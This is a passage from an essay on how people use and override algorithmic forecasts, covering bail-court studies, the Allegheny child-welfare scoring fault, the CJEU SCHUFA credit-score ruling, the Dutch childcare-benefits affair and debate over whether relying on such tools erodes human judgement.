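The two groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

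This is close to what Meehl expected. A few people recognise real broken legs, and most see too many. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones and make only the others follow the algorithm. The judges also had little chance to discover anything for themselves. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. A counsellor who talks to a family for half an hour might do better.

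The study is also weak evidence about overrides on moral grounds. The law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues could treat more misconduct at the same release rate as worse judgement. They point out that this would be much harder at sentencing, where a judge may pursue several aims. The benefits office is more like sentencing, because the counsellor has to weigh need against fairness to other applicants. So the strongest evidence that people override badly comes from a setting where the law had removed most of the moral questions from the judges' decision.

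### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

More encouraging evidence comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, where staff on the child-welfare hotline used the screening tool described in the previous section. For some time after the tool was introduced in August 2016, the system wrongly entered zeros for some items in families' records, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch, excluding those that staff had to investigate.

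The tool showed a score from 1 to 20. It also marked the reports with the highest predicted risk of foster care as "mandatory", so staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The table shows how often staff investigated reports that the tool marked, or should have marked, as mandatory.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Would have deserved the mandatory mark, before the tool existed | 58% |
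| Deserved the mandatory mark, after the tool's introduction | 71% |
| Showed the mandatory mark | 66% |
| Showed the mandatory mark only because of an error | 57% |

Staff took notice of the tool, but they overrode a third of its mandatory marks and were more likely to override a mark that was wrong. Errors were easiest to see in the middle of the scale. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Among the families they then visited, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, but only 15% of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

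These results don't contradict those from the bail courts, because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether staff could detect a broken program, while Angelova and colleagues measured whether judges could improve on a working one. The hotline staff had listened to the call and could open the family's records, where the correct entries were still visible. Most of the errors were also small. The correct score is only a forecast, so staff who agreed with it weren't necessarily right about the child.

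De-Arteaga and colleagues could not run an experiment, because showing staff false scores about real children would have been unethical. They suspect it helped that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It may also have helped that the tool didn't explain its scores, because a summary of the family's history might have discouraged staff from reading the history itself. If so, adding explanations to the tool could make staff less careful.

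### When advice becomes a decision

Programs often print a recommendation next to the forecast, and people respond to both. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Writing about this Kentucky research in *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) stresses that judges' decisions changed even though the predictions had not.

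Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed how much blame judges expected for certain decisions. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may expect to be blamed if the defendant commits a crime, whereas a judge who follows the advice can point to it. A counsellor might likewise refuse the family on $151 because the screen shows "refuse", although she would have paid them if it had shown only "0.30". Refusing would be safer for her, even though she had learned nothing more about the family.

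In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether a credit score can itself be a decision. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about the applicant. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its score. SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculated scores but said the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

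This mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In Case C-634/21, the Court held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused consumer loans to people with poor scores in almost every instance.

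The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, the applicant could ask the lender to explain it, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made. In a later case about another credit agency, in February 2025, the Court said that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

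On this reasoning, whether a forecast counts as a decision depends partly on how people use it. Suppose two benefits offices use the same program, and it gives the family on $151 the same 0.30 in both. Counsellors in the first office depart from the recommendation whenever they find a good reason, while those in the second almost never do. The 0.30 may then count as a decision in the second office but not in the first. The Court didn't specify how strongly someone has to draw on a score, but researchers could at least measure how often people depart from one.

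The Court was interpreting a word in a privacy law, so its ruling doesn't show that SCHUFA's program makes moral judgements. A painted height line at a fairground ride can determine which children the attendant turns away without making any judgement. Somebody exercised judgement in choosing the line's height, as somebody does in setting a program's threshold. But it is possible that nobody at SCHUFA or the lender ever considered whether this applicant should have a loan. Keeping a person in the process doesn't prevent this if she always follows the score.

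### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

People can also refuse exceptions without a program. Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefit, often because of small errors or on suspicion of fraud. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority commonly demanded the entire year's benefit back. For example, a family that received €10,000 in benefit but could prove payment of only €1,900 of its €2,000 share might have to repay all €10,000. Many families fell deeply into debt.

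From 2013, the authority used a learning program to select applications for officials to check, and the program treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials were not told why an application had been selected. But the program only chose which families to examine. The all-or-nothing repayments came from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

Many Dutch laws contain a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule if applying it would be grossly unfair. The law on these benefits had none, so an official who thought a demand for repayment was absurd had nothing to cite in the family's favour. Officials said they had no choice, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, agreed that the law required full repayment, so families who appealed were likely to lose.

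But the missing clause doesn't fully explain what happened. In October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. Parliament didn't add a hardship clause until 2020, so the judges had found room for proportionality in a law that they had previously said left none. They could have practised equity in Aristotle's sense all along by asking what the lawmakers would have said about a family that was €100 short.

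In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a strict law and the administrative courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

The affair shows why we shouldn't compare machines with an ideal counsellor. The officials and judges had all the human abilities that sceptics say a machine lacks, yet most of them applied the rule for more than a decade. A program with a default like D2 in the earlier section, which allows payment when the excess is trivial and the hardship severe, would have treated many of these families better. But someone would have had to write the default and persuade the authority that the law permitted it. Those who finally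 changed the practice included parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament who insisted that the outcome could not be right.

### Whether people lose the habit of judging

Some philosophers worry that people who follow forecasts for years will lose some of their ability to judge. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman base this worry on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtue by habit. On this view, a person becomes generous by repeatedly working out how much to give, to whom and when. Many people get much of their practice in weighing the details of particular cases at work, by deciding whom to hire, whether to approve a loan or how severely to punish someone. If programs take over these decisions, people will practise less, and they may also become worse at judging in their private lives.

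Eisikovits and Feldman think algorithms may well become fairer than people, but that we would still lose something, because exercising judgement is part of living well. Their main example is Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania. A man who had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence and let him work during the day and return to jail at night. He served his sentence and found a new job, but the prosecution appealed, and a higher court made Forer impose the minimum, after which she resigned.

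Forer left because the law no longer let her use the judgement she still had. Her story shows that mandatory rules can drive away people with good judgement, which is worrying for a benefits office, but it doesn't show that using a program makes anyone's judgement worse. Eisikovits and Feldman argue for that conclusion but give no measurements.

Yang (2026) replies to them in *Against Moral Deference*, published in *Dianoia*, an undergraduate philosophy journal at Boston College. Yang considers machines that could choose their own ethical standards and act on them, which are far more advanced than a hardship forecast, and argues that even these need not erode practical wisdom. The worry depends on people deferring to such machines. On Yang's reading of Aristotle, being responsible for an action requires understanding its moral significance, which in turn requires feelings such as fear, shame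 and compassion. A machine without consciousness has no such feelings, so it can't be responsible, and switching it off would not be a punishment that meant anything to its victims. People therefore remain responsible for what they do with its advice, which gives them a strong reason to keep thinking.

Yang builds on Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku's distinction between deferring to an adviser, which means giving up your own judgement, and heeding one, which means listening carefully and then deciding for yourself. Yang thinks heeding a machine could even improve practical wisdom. A hospital committee that let a program compile medical records and estimate survival rates would have more time to discuss whether a longer life matters more than a better one. Members would also learn from disagreeing with the program, whether they found a mistake in its reasoning or in their own.

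Yang adds an argument from reliability. If a machine is right about 95% of individual moral judgements, and a decision requires five of them, it will get all five right only about 77% of the time. With ten, the figure falls to 60%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that any one of them spoils the decision. The same arithmetic applies to people. A committee that was right 90% of the time would get all five judgements right only 59% of the time, so the argument supports leaving decisions to people only if they are more reliable than the machine on individual judgements.

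The dispute largely depends on whether being responsible keeps people thinking. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable reduced their tendency to follow a machine blindly, which supports Yang. The evidence from bail is less favourable. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Accountability to voters led these judges to defer more. Even if Yang is right that nobody can transfer moral responsibility to a machine, an official who expects criticism may care more about blame, and she can shift some of it by saying she followed the recommendation.

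Yang also concedes that tired people may accept a machine's advice because it is easier, but replies that moral decisions usually have high stakes, so people will make the effort. This is plausible for a hospital committee that meets once a week, but less so for a counsellor who has forty files to get through by five o'clock and for whom each family's crisis is also a routine task.

There is little direct evidence about whether skills decline when people rely on a system. The most striking comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. In examinations without the system, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study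 was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed at the same time. Spotting a growth on a screen is also not a moral judgement, though Aristotle compared practical wisdom to perception, and noticing that a family's cupboards are empty may depend on a similar kind of attention.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on moral judgement. A large benefits agency could do so by giving the forecast to a randomly chosen half of its new counsellors. After a year, all of them would work without a forecast and decide the same unfamiliar files, including some in which the important fact was buried in the notes. If Eisikovits and Feldman are right, the counsellors who had used the forecast would overlook more of those facts than the others. If Yang is right, they would overlook fewer, at least if they had argued with the program and not just obeyed it. The Allegheny results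 can't settle this, because the staff who caught the faulty scores had learned their job before there were any scores to rely on.
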